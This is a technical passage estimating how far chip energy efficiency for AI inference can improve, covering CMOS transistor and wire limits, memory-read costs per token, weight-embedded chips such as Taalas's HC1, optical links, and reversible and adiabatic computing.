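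The number of switches comes from the 4-bit multiplier described earlier, whose gates and adders contain 368 transistors. Ho and colleagues round this down to 300, since engineers can often save transistors by designing a circuit as a whole, and assume that 10% of them, or 30, switch in a given operation. The upper end of 3,000 assumes that all 300 switch and that control circuits raise the total tenfold.

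The tenfold allowance comes from the H100. By the square rule, an FP16 multiplier needs about 16 × 300, or 4,800, transistors. The H100 has 148,000 transistors for every FP16 operation it can perform per clock cycle. If a third of those transistors are used for FP16 operations, the chip uses about ten times as many as the multiplier needs.

### Wires

A wire's capacitance per meter hardly changes as chips shrink. It stayed near 2 picofarads per centimeter in industry roadmaps from 2007 to 2022, and the 2022 roadmap forecast no decrease for another 15 years. Even replacing silicon dioxide, the traditional insulator, with a vacuum would reduce capacitance only about fourfold. The tenfold reduction at the optimistic end would also require spreading the wires out, which makes the chip bigger and the wires longer.

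Ho and colleagues estimated wire length by working backward from the H100's power. Dividing 700 watts by the clock rate of 1.83 gigahertz gives the energy per clock cycle, and dividing that by the capacitance per unit length and the number of transistors gives the wire length charged per transistor. Assuming a tenth of the transistors are active, they got about 240 nanometers, or five times the spacing between gates. The calculation overestimates the length by attributing all of the chip's power to wires, and underestimates it by assuming 1 volt when the H100 runs nearer 0.7. Attributing half the power to wires and using 0.7 volts gives 244 nanometers, so the two errors nearly cancel.

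Multiplying the smallest plausible gate spacing by five gives the range of wire lengths. An industry roadmap projects a gate spacing of 38 nanometers by 2037, which implies 190 nanometers of wire. The optimistic end of the range assumes transistors 2.5 nanometers wide, with gates as small as the repeating unit of a silicon crystal.

The printed range for the wires contains an arithmetic error. Multiplying the optimistic inputs gives

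2 × 10⁻¹¹ × 12.5 × 10⁻⁹ × 30 × 0.1² = 7.5 × 10⁻²⁰ joules

or 1.3 × 10¹⁹ operations per joule, ten times the printed 1.3 × 10¹⁸. The paper's own discussion of leakage uses the higher figure. The pessimistic inputs give 2.4 × 10¹³ operations per joule, while the paper has 1.5 × 10¹³.

### How low the supply voltage can go

Voltage matters more than any other property of the wires, because the energy is proportional to its square. Lowering it from 0.7 volts to 0.5 would about halve the energy, and lowering it to 0.1 would cut the energy 49-fold.

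Richard Swanson and James Meindl worked out the theoretical minimum in 1972. A gate's output has to change at least as much as its input, or a signal would fade as it passed from gate to gate. For an ideal transistor, this requires

V ≥ (2kT/e) × ln(1 + S/(2.3 kT/e))

where e is the charge of an electron and S is the change in gate voltage that alters the current tenfold. With S at its ideal value of 60 millivolts, the minimum at room temperature is 36 millivolts. (The formula in Ho and colleagues' paper lacks the logarithm and would give 104.) At 36 millivolts, the current through a transistor that is on is only about four times the current through one that is off, so a working processor would need extensive error correction.

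Leakage sets a higher practical minimum voltage. As the voltage falls, each switch takes less energy but the circuit runs slower, so every transistor leaks for longer during each operation. A 2005 analysis by Bo Zhai and colleagues found that a 16-bit multiplier used the least total energy at about 0.2 volts. More recently, Suman Datta and colleagues argued that circuits need at least 0.5 volts in practice, with 0.2 to limit leakage and 0.3 to deliver enough current for speed. Ho and colleagues set the lower end of their range at 0.1 volts to include Zhai's estimate and exclude 36 millivolts.

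NVIDIA has tested the lower part of this range on a small scale. Dally describes a test chip, made on a 5-nanometer process, that reached 95.6 trillion 4-bit operations per joule at 0.46 volts. This is five times Rubin's peak FP4 efficiency, on an older process. But the chip measured only 0.15 square millimeters, and half of its input values were zeros, which reduces switching. Its clock also slowed from 1,760 megahertz at 1.05 volts to 152 megahertz at 0.46 volts. A full-size chip running at the lower voltage would need about 12 times as many multipliers to maintain its throughput, so higher silicon costs would offset much of the energy savings.

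Ho and colleagues left leakage out of their final formula. The best modern transistors leak so little that 80 billion of them would lose about 0.01 watts in total, but they have a high threshold voltage, and a fast 0.1-volt chip would need a low one. Lowering the threshold by 240 millivolts would increase leakage 10,000-fold, and at 0.1 volts the chip would lose about 16 watts. The H100's FP16 arithmetic would take only 3.4 watts at the efficiency the paper calculates. Leakage therefore seems too large to ignore at the optimistic end of the voltage range, and the paper lists this problem as future work.

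### The result: about 200 times an H100

Ho and colleagues repeatedly drew a random value from each range and calculated the resulting efficiency. They drew on a logarithmic scale, so a value between 30 and 300 switches was as likely as one between 300 and 3,000. The geometric mean of the results was 4.7 × 10¹⁵ FP4 operations per joule.

The simulated average makes sense. At the logarithmic midpoint of every range, the transistors alone would allow 1.9 × 10¹⁶ operations per joule and the wires alone 1.8 × 10¹⁶, which gives 9 × 10¹⁵ when their energies are added. The simulated average is about half that because a high sampled energy for either the transistors or the wires greatly reduces the operations per joule. The arithmetic error in the printed wire range evidently did not affect the simulation, since the average could not otherwise have exceeded 3.6 × 10¹⁵.

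To compare this with the H100, they divided by 16, assuming that energy grows with the square of precision. This gives a limit of 2.9 × 10¹⁴ FP16 operations per joule, 207 times the H100's 1.4 × 10¹². The standard deviation was 0.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of 5 in either direction, so the range is about 40 to 1,000 times the H100's efficiency. The published summary by Ho and colleagues rounds this to 50 to 1,000. The range reflects the spread of their assumptions, and the true limit could lie outside it.

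### What the estimate leaves out

The paper's definition of a CMOS processor requires it to be digital, represent bits by electric charge, lose the energy of each switch as heat, and keep its memory separate from its logic. The definition excludes analog circuits, optical links, circuits that recover their charge, arithmetic inside memory, and carbon nanotube wires. A machine that used any of these could exceed the paper's limit without contradicting its calculation.

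The estimate also omits the energy that real processors use to move data over longer distances. Although the definition separates memory from logic, the formula includes only the short wires inside the arithmetic circuit. At 4.7 × 10¹⁵ operations per joule, each operation uses 0.2 femtojoules. Sending one bit through a millimeter of today's wire takes 42 femtojoules, enough for about 200 operations. Reading a 4-bit number from external memory takes about 20 picojoules, so the chip would have to use each number it fetched some 94,000 times before the arithmetic took as much energy as the fetch.

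The estimate is therefore an upper limit for the arithmetic part of a chip. A complete processor of this kind would fall short of that limit by an amount that depends mostly on how often it could reuse its data.

### Headroom from a 2026 chip

Rubin is now a better starting point than the H100. The table compares it with the estimated limit at three precisions, using the same square rule to convert. The last column uses NVIDIA's figures for a whole 100-megawatt site, which include power for everything around the chips.

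| Precision | Estimated CMOS limit, FLOP per joule | Rubin at 1,800 W | Headroom of the chip | Headroom of the site |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| FP4 | 4.7 × 10¹⁵ | 1.9 × 10¹³ | 240 | 340 |
| FP8 | 1.2 × 10¹⁵ | 9.7 × 10¹² | 120 | 170 |
| FP16 | 2.9 × 10¹⁴ | 2.2 × 10¹² | 130 | 180 |

FP4 has the most room to improve because, under the square rule, halving the bits should give a fourfold gain, but Rubin gets only a twofold gain. If the simulated results follow a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, the chance that the limit is more than 1,000 times above Rubin is about 19% at FP4 and 10% at FP8.

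The odds look worse once we work out what a machine would need to get there. The next table assumes switches that use 100 kT, the minimum given by Mamaluy and colleagues and about a hundredth of what today's transistors use. It also assumes the gate spacing the industry expects for 2037 and wires with today's capacitance per meter. Rubin uses 51 femtojoules per FP4 operation.

| Switches per FP4 operation | Supply voltage | Energy per operation | Gain over Rubin |
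|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.2 V | 0.06 fJ | 890 |
| 30 | 0.5 V | 0.30 fJ | 170 |
| 300 | 0.2 V | 0.58 fJ | 89 |
| 300 | 0.5 V | 3.0 fJ | 17 |

Even the first row falls slightly short of a thousandfold gain, and it describes a multiplier with no control circuits, running slowly at the voltage where leakage starts to outweigh the savings. The last row assumes a tenfold overhead and a voltage that Datta and colleagues consider practical. Its 17-fold gain is close to the 23-fold gain that follows from Dally's forecast and TSMC's roadmap. In every row, charging the wires takes more than three-quarters of the energy, so switches that used less than the 100 kT minimum would add little to the gain.

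## Memory and the cost of moving data

Cheaper arithmetic saves only the energy that arithmetic uses. In 1967 the computer designer Gene Amdahl made the same point about time: speeding up one part of a program leaves the rest as slow as before. Suppose one part of a machine uses a share s of its energy. Making that part k times as efficient improves the whole machine by a factor of

gain = 1/(1 − s + s/k)

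If one part of a chip uses a fraction s of its energy, improving that part can make the chip at most 1/(1 − s) times as efficient. If arithmetic takes half of the energy, for example, making it a thousand times more efficient makes the chip only about twice as efficient.

### One token from a 70-billion-weight model

An ordinary language model uses every one of its weights to generate each token. For a model with 70 billion 8-bit weights, the energy for one token is roughly as follows:

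1. The chip reads 5.6 × 10¹¹ bits from external memory. At 5 picojoules per bit, this takes 2.8 joules.
2. Each weight needs one multiplication and one addition, or 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP in all. At 10¹³ FLOP per joule, they take 0.014 joules.

Circuit designers usually estimate a chip's energy per token in two parts, arithmetic and memory reads, according to *Any-Rate* (2026), a paper on compressing model weights. Arithmetic accounts for half a percent of the total, so eliminating its energy use would reduce the total by a factor of 1.005, while eliminating the energy used by memory reads would reduce it by a factor of 200.

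Reading a model's weights from memory also takes much longer than the arithmetic done with them. AI chips keep their weights in high-bandwidth memory (HBM), stacks of memory chips mounted beside the processor. *Challenges and Research Directions for Large Language Model Inference Hardware* (Ma and Patterson, 2026) lists eight stacks for NVIDIA's Rubin and 2,048 gigabytes per second for each stack of HBM4, the newest generation. At that combined rate, reading the 70 gigabytes of weights takes 4.3 milliseconds. Rubin could finish the arithmetic in 8 microseconds at its peak FP8 speed, so its multipliers would be idle 99.8% of the time.

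### Sharing the weights among users

A chip can fetch a block of weights once and apply it to many users' tokens before fetching the next block. With 200 users, each user's share of the 2.8 joules spent fetching weights falls to 0.014 joules, equal to the energy used for the arithmetic.

The chip also has to read each user's stored context. To choose the next token, the model compares its current position with every earlier token in the conversation, using numbers it saved when it processed those tokens. Because these numbers depend on the user's text, conversations can share them only where they open with identical text. Patel and Singh (2026), in *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*, calculate that Llama 3 70B stores 1.3 gigabytes for a context of 4,096 tokens and 42.9 gigabytes for 131,072 tokens, at 16 bits per number. The chip reads all of this stored data again for every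 new token.

The table adds these reads to the example, still at 5 picojoules per bit.

| Users | Context per user | Weight reads | Context reads | Arithmetic | Total per token | Gain if arithmetic were free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,096 tokens | 2.8 J | 0.054 J | 0.014 J | 2.87 J | 1.005 |
| 200 | 4,096 tokens | 0.014 J | 0.054 J | 0.014 J | 0.082 J | 1.2 |
| 2,000 | 4,096 tokens | 0.0014 J | 0.054 J | 0.014 J | 0.069 J | 1.25 |
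| 200 | 131,072 tokens | 0.014 J | 1.7 J | 0.014 J | 1.75 J | 1.01 |

The table omits the arithmetic on the stored context, which adds only about 2% to the energy of reading that context. Beyond 200 users, sharing saves little more, because the context reads per token stay the same. Sharing also lengthens the wait between tokens. With 200 users and short contexts, the chip reads 338 gigabytes in each round, so each user gets a token every 21 milliseconds at best. The long contexts would fill 8.6 terabytes, more than 20 times the capacity of eight 48-gigabyte stacks.

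Model designers have already reduced the memory that the context takes up. Llama 3 70B has 64 attention heads, the units that compare tokens, and each group of eight shares one set of stored numbers. Without this sharing, the context would take up eight times as much memory.

Real chips use more energy than this example because it leaves out much of what they use energy for. *Photons = Tokens* (Litowitz, Polson and Sokolov, 2026) cites measurements of 0.0001 to 0.002 watt-hours per output token, depending on the model's size. That is 0.36 to 7.2 joules, at least four times the table's figure for 200 users with short contexts. In *RPU*, Adiletta, Wei and Brooks (2026) ran a 70-billion-weight Llama model for 32 users on four NVIDIA H100 chips. While generating text, the chips used only 32% of their peak memory bandwidth but still drew 34% of their rated power. *RPU* puts memory's share of the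 energy at 30% to 50% when a chip serves few users. By Amdahl's law, memory that used no energy would make such a chip only 1.4 to 2 times as efficient, unless the designers also cut the energy used to move data across the processor and keep idle circuits powered.

### External memory in 2026

Five picojoules per bit is still a reasonable figure for the newest memory, but estimates differ by a factor of two. Olgun and colleagues measured H200 memory drawing 248 watts while delivering 4.52 terabytes per second, or 6.9 picojoules per bit. They then used a model based on their measurements to estimate the figure for HBM4. *LLMET* (2026), a study of memory built on top of processors, uses a lower figure for HBM3E, the generation used in the H200, and Adiletta and colleagues cite one lower still.

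| Memory | Energy per bit | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| HBM3E | 3.4 pJ | figure cited by Adiletta and colleagues |
| HBM3E | 5.7 pJ | figure used in *LLMET*, including the interface |
| HBM3E | 6.9 pJ | measurement by Olgun and colleagues under heavy load |
| HBM4 | 3.1 pJ | Ma and Patterson's rough figure of 40 W at 1,638 GB/s |
| HBM4 | 6.2 to 6.7 pJ | model by Olgun and colleagues |
| DDR5, ordinary server memory | 29 pJ | Ma and Patterson's rough figure of 12 W at 51 GB/s |

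The measured value includes power that the memory draws even when idle, which helps explain why it is the highest figure for HBM3E. Depending on which HBM figure is used, reading the weights would take as much energy as the arithmetic at between 120 and 280 users.

Samsung claims in an announcement carried by Design & Reuse that HBM4 is 40% more power-efficient than HBM3E. The model by Olgun and colleagues gives a saving of 4% to 10% at equal speed, depending on HBM4's voltages, and at most 6% when each generation runs at its top speed. The model accounts for HBM4's lower voltages but not for any improvement in the memory chips themselves, so it may underestimate the saving. Still, by Amdahl's law, lower voltage alone probably cannot explain Samsung's figure. SemiAnalysis reports that Samsung cut the voltage of the connection to the processor from 1.1 to 0.75 volts, which reduces the energy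 used there by about 54%. But Adiletta and colleagues cite a breakdown in which that connection accounts for only 14% of the memory's energy, so the overall saving would be about 7%.

### Bringing memory closer to the arithmetic

Most of the energy used to read a bit from memory goes into moving it through the stack. Adiletta and colleagues estimate 0.18 picojoules per bit for opening a row of memory cells and 0.25 for the interface to the processor. Nearly all of the remaining 3 picojoules goes into wires, at 0.2 picojoules per millimeter across a memory chip and 0.15 for each layer of the stack that the bit passes through. Moving a bit one millimeter takes about five times as much energy in a memory chip as in the logic chip described earlier, partly because memory runs at a higher voltage.

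Smaller memories can use less energy per bit because their wires are shorter. Adiletta and colleagues modeled an HBM stack with about a sixtieth of the usual capacity and correspondingly shorter wires. They estimated that it would use 1.45 picojoules per bit, 2.4 times less than HBM3E. Holding 70 gigabytes would take about 90 such stacks.

Putting the processor underneath the memory also shortens the wires. Ma and Patterson estimate that doing the arithmetic in the bottom layer of an HBM stack cuts the memory's power two- to threefold at the same bandwidth. According to TrendForce's *Hot Chips 2026* (2026), Samsung claims that zHBM, a design that stacks the memory vertically on the processor, is 70% more power-efficient than a standard stack of HBM4E, the next version of HBM. Ma and Patterson also estimate that small digital processors on the memory chips themselves could deliver 5 to 10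 times the usual bandwidth per watt. But each processor could use only the 32 to 64 megabytes in its own part of the memory, and it is hard to write software that splits a large model into pieces that small. Analog arithmetic inside the memory array would shorten the path further.

In the example with 200 users and short contexts, cutting memory energy threefold would reduce the total from 82 to 37 millijoules, a 2.2-fold improvement. A tenfold cut would improve the total 3.9-fold, because the arithmetic would still use 14 millijoules. Heat limits how much arithmetic logic a stack can hold. Ma and Patterson suggest running the logic slowly and at low voltage, which suits text generation because generating text needs little arithmetic for each byte read.

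### Putting all the weights on the chip

Small memories inside the processor use far less energy than external memory. Lemieux and Overton list 7.5 picojoules for reading 64 bits from an 8-kilobyte on-chip memory, or 0.12 picojoules per bit. At that rate, reading all 70 billion weights takes 0.066 joules. Including the context and the arithmetic, a single user's token would take 0.081 joules, about the same as when 200 users share external memory and 35 times less than when one user has it alone.

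The low figure applies only if each weight sits within a fraction of a millimeter of the multiplier that uses it. Reading from the A100's large shared memory takes 4.7 picojoules per bit, close to the energy needed to go off the chip.

On-chip memory also takes up a lot of silicon. It normally uses six transistors per bit, a design called SRAM. Even at 0.021 square micrometers per cell, typical of the densest current processes, 70 gigabytes would cover 118 square centimeters. That is the area of 14 full-size chips, without counting any multipliers, whereas two HBM stacks can hold the same data. Adiletta and colleagues say that a 70-billion-weight model needs four of Cerebras's wafer-sized chips or hundreds of Groq's chips. Both companies designed their chips around on-chip memory, but Ma and Patterson note that both later had to add external memory.

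*LLMET* models a denser alternative, a memory with two transistors per bit built in layers directly on top of the logic. The paper lists 0.5 to 2.8 picojoules per bit for on-chip memories, including both this kind and the ordinary kind, compared with 5.7 for HBM3E. Each layer holds 128 megabytes, so storing the whole example model would take more than 500 layers. Such memory is more useful as a large cache for the data the processor needs most often.

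### Reading fewer bits

External memory energy is proportional to the number of bits read, so 4-bit weights use half as much as 8-bit weights, and 1-bit weights would use an eighth. The percentage saved hardly depends on the hardware. *Any-Rate* compares compression methods at equal accuracy and finds that tripling the energy of memory access, or making the arithmetic ten times less efficient, changes this percentage by less than 0.4 points. Patel and Singh describe methods that compress weights to 3 or 4 bits with little loss of accuracy. If the weights, the context and the arithmetic all used 4 bits, energy use in the example with 200 users would fall from 82 to 27 millijoules, a threefold reduction.

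Skipping zero weights saves less than the fraction of zeros suggests, because the chip must also read their positions. Suppose two of every four weights are zero. There are six possible arrangements, which take 3 bits to record. Four 8-bit weights then take 19 bits instead of 32, a 1.7-fold reduction. With 4-bit weights, the reduction is 1.45-fold. With 1-bit weights, the group would take 5 bits instead of 4, so skipping zeros would increase the amount of data read. Irregular patterns of zeros need even more bookkeeping, and Xu and colleagues warn that it can cancel the energy savings.

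A mixture-of-experts model reads fewer weights because it sends each token to only a few of its parts, called experts. In Patel and Singh's table, Mixtral 8×7B has 46.7 billion weights but uses only 12.9 billion for any one token. For a single user, this cuts the reading 3.6-fold. Large groups of users lose this advantage because their tokens go to different experts, so the chip reads nearly all the experts. By the same method as before, it would take about 720 users instead of 200 to bring the energy of reading weights down to that of the arithmetic.

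### Chips with the weights built in

A chip made for just one model can have the weights built into its circuits, so it doesn't have to fetch them. The Toronto startup Taalas has built such a chip, the HC1, which runs Meta's Llama 3.1 8B and contains all 8 billion of its weights. The Next Platform's *Taalas Etches AI Models Onto Transistors To Rocket Boost Inference* (2026) quotes the company's co-founder Ljubisa Bajic as saying that a single transistor stores a 4-bit weight and multiplies by it. Taalas has not explained how this works. Rewritable SRAM on the same chip holds the users' contexts.

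Bajic's *The path to ubiquitous AI* reports that Taalas's HC1 generates 17,000 tokens per second for one user, nearly ten times the speed of the fastest rival, at a tenth of the power. Taalas measured this speed itself, with 1,000 tokens in and 1,000 out. It also tested NVIDIA's B200, but took its figures for three other rivals from the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis. Anyone can check the speed with the public demo, but the power is less certain. Bajic told The Next Platform that a card draws about 200 watts, while The Kaitchup's *Taalas HC1* gives 250.

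If a card serves one user at a time, it uses 12 to 15 millijoules per token by these figures. Reading the same model's weights from external memory, at 4 bits per weight, would take 160 millijoules per token, so the claimed tenfold saving is plausible. NVIDIA's B300 used 347 to 994 millijoules per token on another small model in the test described earlier. But by the method above, an ideal chip with external memory would use about 10 millijoules per token when serving 200 users with contexts of this length. The HC1's main achievement is to use about that little energy per token for a single user, at a speed that shared chips can't approach.

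The speed came with a loss of quality. The HC1 uses a mixture of 3-bit and 6-bit weights, and Bajic acknowledges "some quality degradations relative to GPU benchmarks." The Kaitchup, whose author worked on evaluation for Taalas as a contractor, says the compression "clearly impacts model quality." Neither gives a figure for the loss. Taalas plans to use standard 4-bit numbers in its second generation, HC2.

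Changing the model means making new chips. Taalas says that only two of the chip's metal layers have to change, and that it can go from new weights to working cards in two months. On an existing card, a customer can adjust the context length and fine-tune the model by adding small sets of extra weights, called adapters, but cannot replace the base model. When Taalas announced the HC1 in February 2026, Llama 3.1 8B was already a year and a half old.

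Stored context limits this kind of chip more than the weights do. By Patel and Singh's formula, an 8-billion-weight Llama model needs 537 megabytes for 4,096 tokens of context at 16 bits per number. Holding that in SRAM would take 26 billion transistors, about half of the HC1's 53 billion. Long documents would need lower precision, more chips or external memory, and with external memory the chip would again spend energy reading it.

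Larger models have to be spread over many chips. Taalas expects HC2 to hold 20 billion weights per chip, so the 671 billion weights of DeepSeek R1 would take about 34. The company's figure of 12,000 tokens per second for that model comes from a simulation. AMD completed its purchase of Taalas in November 2026. *AMD, 3조8000억원 규모 탈라스 인수 완료…AI 추론 공략* (박, 2026) reports a price of about $2.9 billion. Up to $1.4 billion of that depends on conditions being met. DQ Channels' *AMD acquires Taalas to sharpen its AI inference edge* reports that AMD will build the technology into its line of AI chips and combine it with its GPUs.

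### Optical links and the floor for sending a bit

An electrical signal weakens as it travels along a wire, so a longer link needs a stronger signal or more amplification. Light in a glass fiber hardly weakens over the length of a building, so an optical link uses nearly all its energy at its two ends. A laser and a modulator turn electrical signals into light at one end, and a detector turns the light back into electrical signals at the other.

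According to NVIDIA's 2025 figures, a conventional plug-in optical module uses 30 watts to carry 1.6 trillion bits per second, or 19 picojoules per bit. Moving the optics into the same package as the switch chip reduced this to 9 watts, or 5.6 picojoules per bit, because the electrical signal no longer has to cross a circuit board first. Each link has two ends, so it would use about 11 picojoules per bit, slightly more than the 8 listed earlier for the A100's electrical links, and at present optics mostly lets chips connect over longer distances.

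Even optical links that used no energy would save little in the example. If eight chips split every layer of the model between them, they have to pass 8,192 numbers among themselves twice in each of its 80 layers. At 16 bits per number, this comes to roughly 300 million bits per token, or 2.4 millijoules at 8 picojoules per bit, which is 3% of the 82 millijoules. Better links would matter more if they let chips read weights and contexts from distant memory. This would multiply the traffic many times, so the links would have to use well under a picojoule per bit to avoid adding much to the energy of the memory itself.

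Physics allows far less than that. Claude Shannon's formula for the capacity of a noisy channel implies that a signal received against thermal noise must carry at least kT ln 2 per bit, the same amount as the Landauer limit, though not all of this energy has to be lost as heat. A light pulse needs more, because light comes in photons. An ideal detector needs about 27 photons per pulse to miss only one pulse in a trillion. At a wavelength of 1.3 micrometers, that is 4 attojoules per pulse, or 2 attojoules per bit if half of the bits are dark. Ordinary detectors need more because they also have to charge the input of a transistor. Charging one femtofarad to half a volt takes about 3,000 electrons, which requires 3,000 photons, or half a femtojoule.

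An ordinary wire could also use much less energy. The 230 kT (10⁻¹⁸ joules) that a gate needs for reliability does not depend on the wire's length. A signal of only one millivolt puts that much energy on a one-centimeter wire. Real circuits use hundreds of millivolts because their transistors need that much to switch and because neighboring wires cause interference far greater than thermal noise.

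A thousandfold improvement on the example with 200 users would leave 82 microjoules per token. The chip reads 13.5 billion bits for each token, so even if arithmetic used no energy, it could use only 6 femtojoules per bit. At 42 femtojoules per millimeter, that would move a bit 0.14 millimeters through today's wire. Building the weights into the chip would raise the distance only to 0.18 millimeters, because most of the bits it reads are the user's stored context.

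## Computing without erasing information

A circuit that recovered most of the energy it puts into its wires, instead of turning it into heat, could move bits much farther with the same energy consumption. Recovering that energy requires logic that can undo each of its steps and a power supply that raises and lowers its voltage gradually. A machine with both is called a reversible computer.

Landauer considered a computer that never deleted anything but gave up on the idea. According to Quanta Magazine's *How Can AI Researchers Save Energy?*, he reasoned that it would need a record of every operation, and that the records would soon fill its memory.

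### Compute, copy, uncompute

In 1973 Charles Bennett, a younger colleague of Landauer's at IBM, found a way to clear the record without erasing it:

1. Run the program forward and write a record of each step in spare memory.
2. Copy the answer onto blank memory, which loses no information.
3. Run the program backward, using the record to undo each step and clearing the record along the way.

The machine ends up with the input, the answer and blank memory. Vitányi (2005), in *Time, Space, and Energy in Reversible Computing*, notes that Lecerf published a reversible construction in 1963 that few people noticed.

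The usual building block for reversible logic is the Toffoli gate. It takes three bits and flips the third if the first two are both 1. Running the gate twice restores all three bits, so its outputs determine its inputs. If the third bit starts at 0, it ends up as the AND of the other two.

Suppose a circuit must check whether three inputs, x, y and z, are all 1. It has two scratch bits, t and w, and an answer bit, r, all starting at 0. The table shows how these bits change when all three inputs are 1.

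| Step | Operation | t | w | r |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | Flip t if x and y are both 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | Flip w if t and z are both 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 3 | Copy the result: flip r if w is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 4 | Repeat step 2 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | Repeat step 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 |

The scratch bits return to 0 whatever the inputs are. Without steps 4 and 5, they would hold values that depend on the data, and the computer would have to erase them before the next calculation. The circuit uses five gates where an ordinary one uses two. A designer could write the second AND straight into r and use only three gates, but Bennett's method has to work for any program, so it can't rely on such shortcuts.

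### The overhead in time and memory

The basic method takes about twice as long as the original program and needs a record as long as the whole run. Bennett later shortened the record by saving copies of the working memory as checkpoints.

Suppose a machine splits a million-step program into 1,000 segments of 1,000 steps. After each segment, it saves a checkpoint and runs the segment backward to clear the record, so the record never exceeds 1,000 steps. To keep checkpoints from accumulating, the machine can clear an old one by rerunning the segment that produced it. If it handles the segments in groups of ten, and the groups in tens again, it never holds more than 28 checkpoints. Every ten forward runs need nine backward runs to clear the checkpoints between them, so each of the three levels multiplies the work by 1.9. Clearing the record doubles the work, so the program takes 2 × 1.9³, or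 about 14, times its original number of steps.

In general, according to Vitányi, a program that runs for T steps and uses S units of memory has a reversible version that takes time proportional to T and memory proportional to S × T^ε. The exponent ε can be any number above zero, but smaller values make the running time a larger multiple of T.

Neural networks are easier to reverse than most programs. Their main operation adds a product to a running total, and subtracting the product undoes it. Only the multiplier's intermediate bits need the compute-and-uncompute cycle. Rounding is an exception because it drops the last digits of the total, which the machine must either keep or erase.

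### What a reversible machine still has to erase

After the backward run, the machine still holds the input and the answer, and it has to clear both eventually to make room for new work. Vitányi gives the minimum for a machine that starts with data x and ends with only y. Apart from a small correction, the number of bits it must supply or erase is

E = C(x|y) + C(y|x)

where C(x|y) is the length of the shortest program that produces x when given y. The second term counts the bits the machine has to take in, which release no heat under Landauer's principle. The first term counts the bits it has to erase.

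Sorting is a simple example, because the original order of a list can't be recovered from the sorted list alone. For a million different numbers in random order, the lost order amounts to 18.5 million bits. Erasing them at the Landauer limit would release 53 femtojoules of heat, about half the energy that Rubin uses for a single FP8 operation.

Reaching this minimum can take impractically long. To erase as few bits as possible, a machine must first compress the data, and searching for the shortest description of n bits can take a number of steps that grows as 2ⁿ. Vitányi describes data for which each of a long series of increases in computing time reduces the number of bits erased.

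These amounts of heat are far too small to matter in a chip. Erasing the 1.3 gigabytes of context that Llama 3 70B stores for 4,096 tokens would release 30 picojoules at the limit, compared with 82 millijoules for generating one token. Erasing information matters because real circuits waste much more energy doing it than the limit of kT ln 2 per bit, as *RENESIS* points out for gates that recover their energy.

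### Charging a wire slowly

An ordinary gate wastes energy by applying the full supply voltage all at once. Suppose instead that the supply voltage climbs gradually, so that it stays only slightly above the voltage of the wire. This is adiabatic charging. The loss for a capacitance C charged to a voltage V through a resistance R follows in three steps:

1. The charge needed is CV. If it flows steadily over a time T, the current is CV/T.
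2. A current I in a resistance R releases heat at the rate I²R, which adds up to I²RT over the whole ramp.
3. Substituting the current gives a loss of (RC/T) × CV².

The usual loss is CV²/2, so charging slowly over a time T reduces it by a factor of T/(2RC). The formula holds when T is much longer than RC, the time the wire takes to respond to a sudden change. A thousandfold saving therefore needs a ramp of about 2,000 RC. The same amount is lost when the voltage ramps down and the charge flows back to the supply.

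The table is based on an assumed capacitance and resistance of 1 femtofarad and 10 kilohms for a small gate, and of 0.2 picofarads and 1 kilohm (including the driver's resistance) for a one-millimeter wire.

| Saving | Ramp time | Gate (RC = 10 ps) | 1 mm wire (RC = 200 ps) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 times | 20 RC | 0.2 ns | 4 ns |
| 100 times | 200 RC | 2 ns | 40 ns |
| 1,000 times | 2,000 RC | 20 ns | 400 ns |

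In the example with 200 users, a thousandfold improvement allows 6 femtojoules per bit. With a ramp of 2.8 nanoseconds, that energy would move a bit 1 millimeter instead of 0.14. Each wire would then carry fewer bits per second, so the chip would need more wires.

### Why the circuit needs its old inputs

The supply can recover a wire's charge only if it starts its downward ramp at the voltage the wire already has. If the wire holds a 1 and the circuit connects it to a supply at zero volts, the charge rushes out and CV²/2 becomes heat. The circuit therefore needs a signal that indicates whether the wire holds a 0 or a 1 when it is time to discharge it. The inputs that produced the value can provide this signal if nothing has overwritten them.

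One solution is to apply Bennett's method through the power supply. Each stage of logic stays powered until the later stages have finished, and then the stages power down in reverse order. The gates can be ordinary ANDs and ORs because each gate's inputs are still present when its output discharges. Hänninen, Lu and colleagues (2013), in *Energy Recovery and Logical Reversibility in Adiabatic CMOS Multiplier*, simulated a multiplier of this kind and estimated how many bit erasures remained. However, a stage can't start a new calculation until the whole chain has run forward and back.

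Frank and Edwards list other losses that remain no matter how slowly the voltage changes. A diode in the charging path always drops some voltage. A transistor wastes energy if it turns on while its two ends are at different voltages, or if it turns off while current is flowing. In simulations of shift registers on old 350- and 180-nanometer processes, circuits designed to avoid these losses used as little as about 2 attojoules per transistor. Charging the 10 femtofarads of wiring assumed in the simulations would normally take 16 femtojoules at 1.8 volts.

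Simpler circuits avoid only some of the losses. Pyrzowski, Łukowski and Todri-Sanial (2026), in *Evaluation of Power-Clock Waveforms for Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic*, simulated one such design on a 16-nanometer process. Single gates used up to 3.83 times less energy than ordinary ones, and an adder used up to 5.3 times less. *Evaluating Positive Feedback Adiabatic Logic in 16nm FinFET with a Realistic Power-Clock* (2026) attributes the remaining losses to three causes: transistors stop conducting before they have moved all the charge, the output charges once more than necessary, and complicated gates lose more than simple ones.

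### Throughput at a fixed power

Slow charging reduces energy per operation and speed together, so a reversible machine needs more gates to do more work. If each gate performs f operations per second, its ramp time is proportional to 1/f, and its loss per operation is proportional to f. Its power is the loss per operation times the rate, or af², where a is a constant. For N gates and a total power P:

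P = N × a × f²

operations per second = N × f = √(P × N/a)

At a fixed power, throughput grows as the square root of the number of gates. A thousandfold increase takes a million times as many gates, each running at a thousandth of the speed and dissipating a thousandth as much energy per operation.

von Hippel (2025), in *Vaire Computing aims to tame the AI energy crisis*, quotes Hannah Earley on a small case of this rule. Earley is the author of *Engines of Parsimony* and a co-founder of Vaire, a London startup that designs reversible chips. In her example, a chip with half the clock speed uses a quarter of the energy. That quarter refers to energy per second, because the chip also does half as many operations. Two such chips match the original's speed on half the power.

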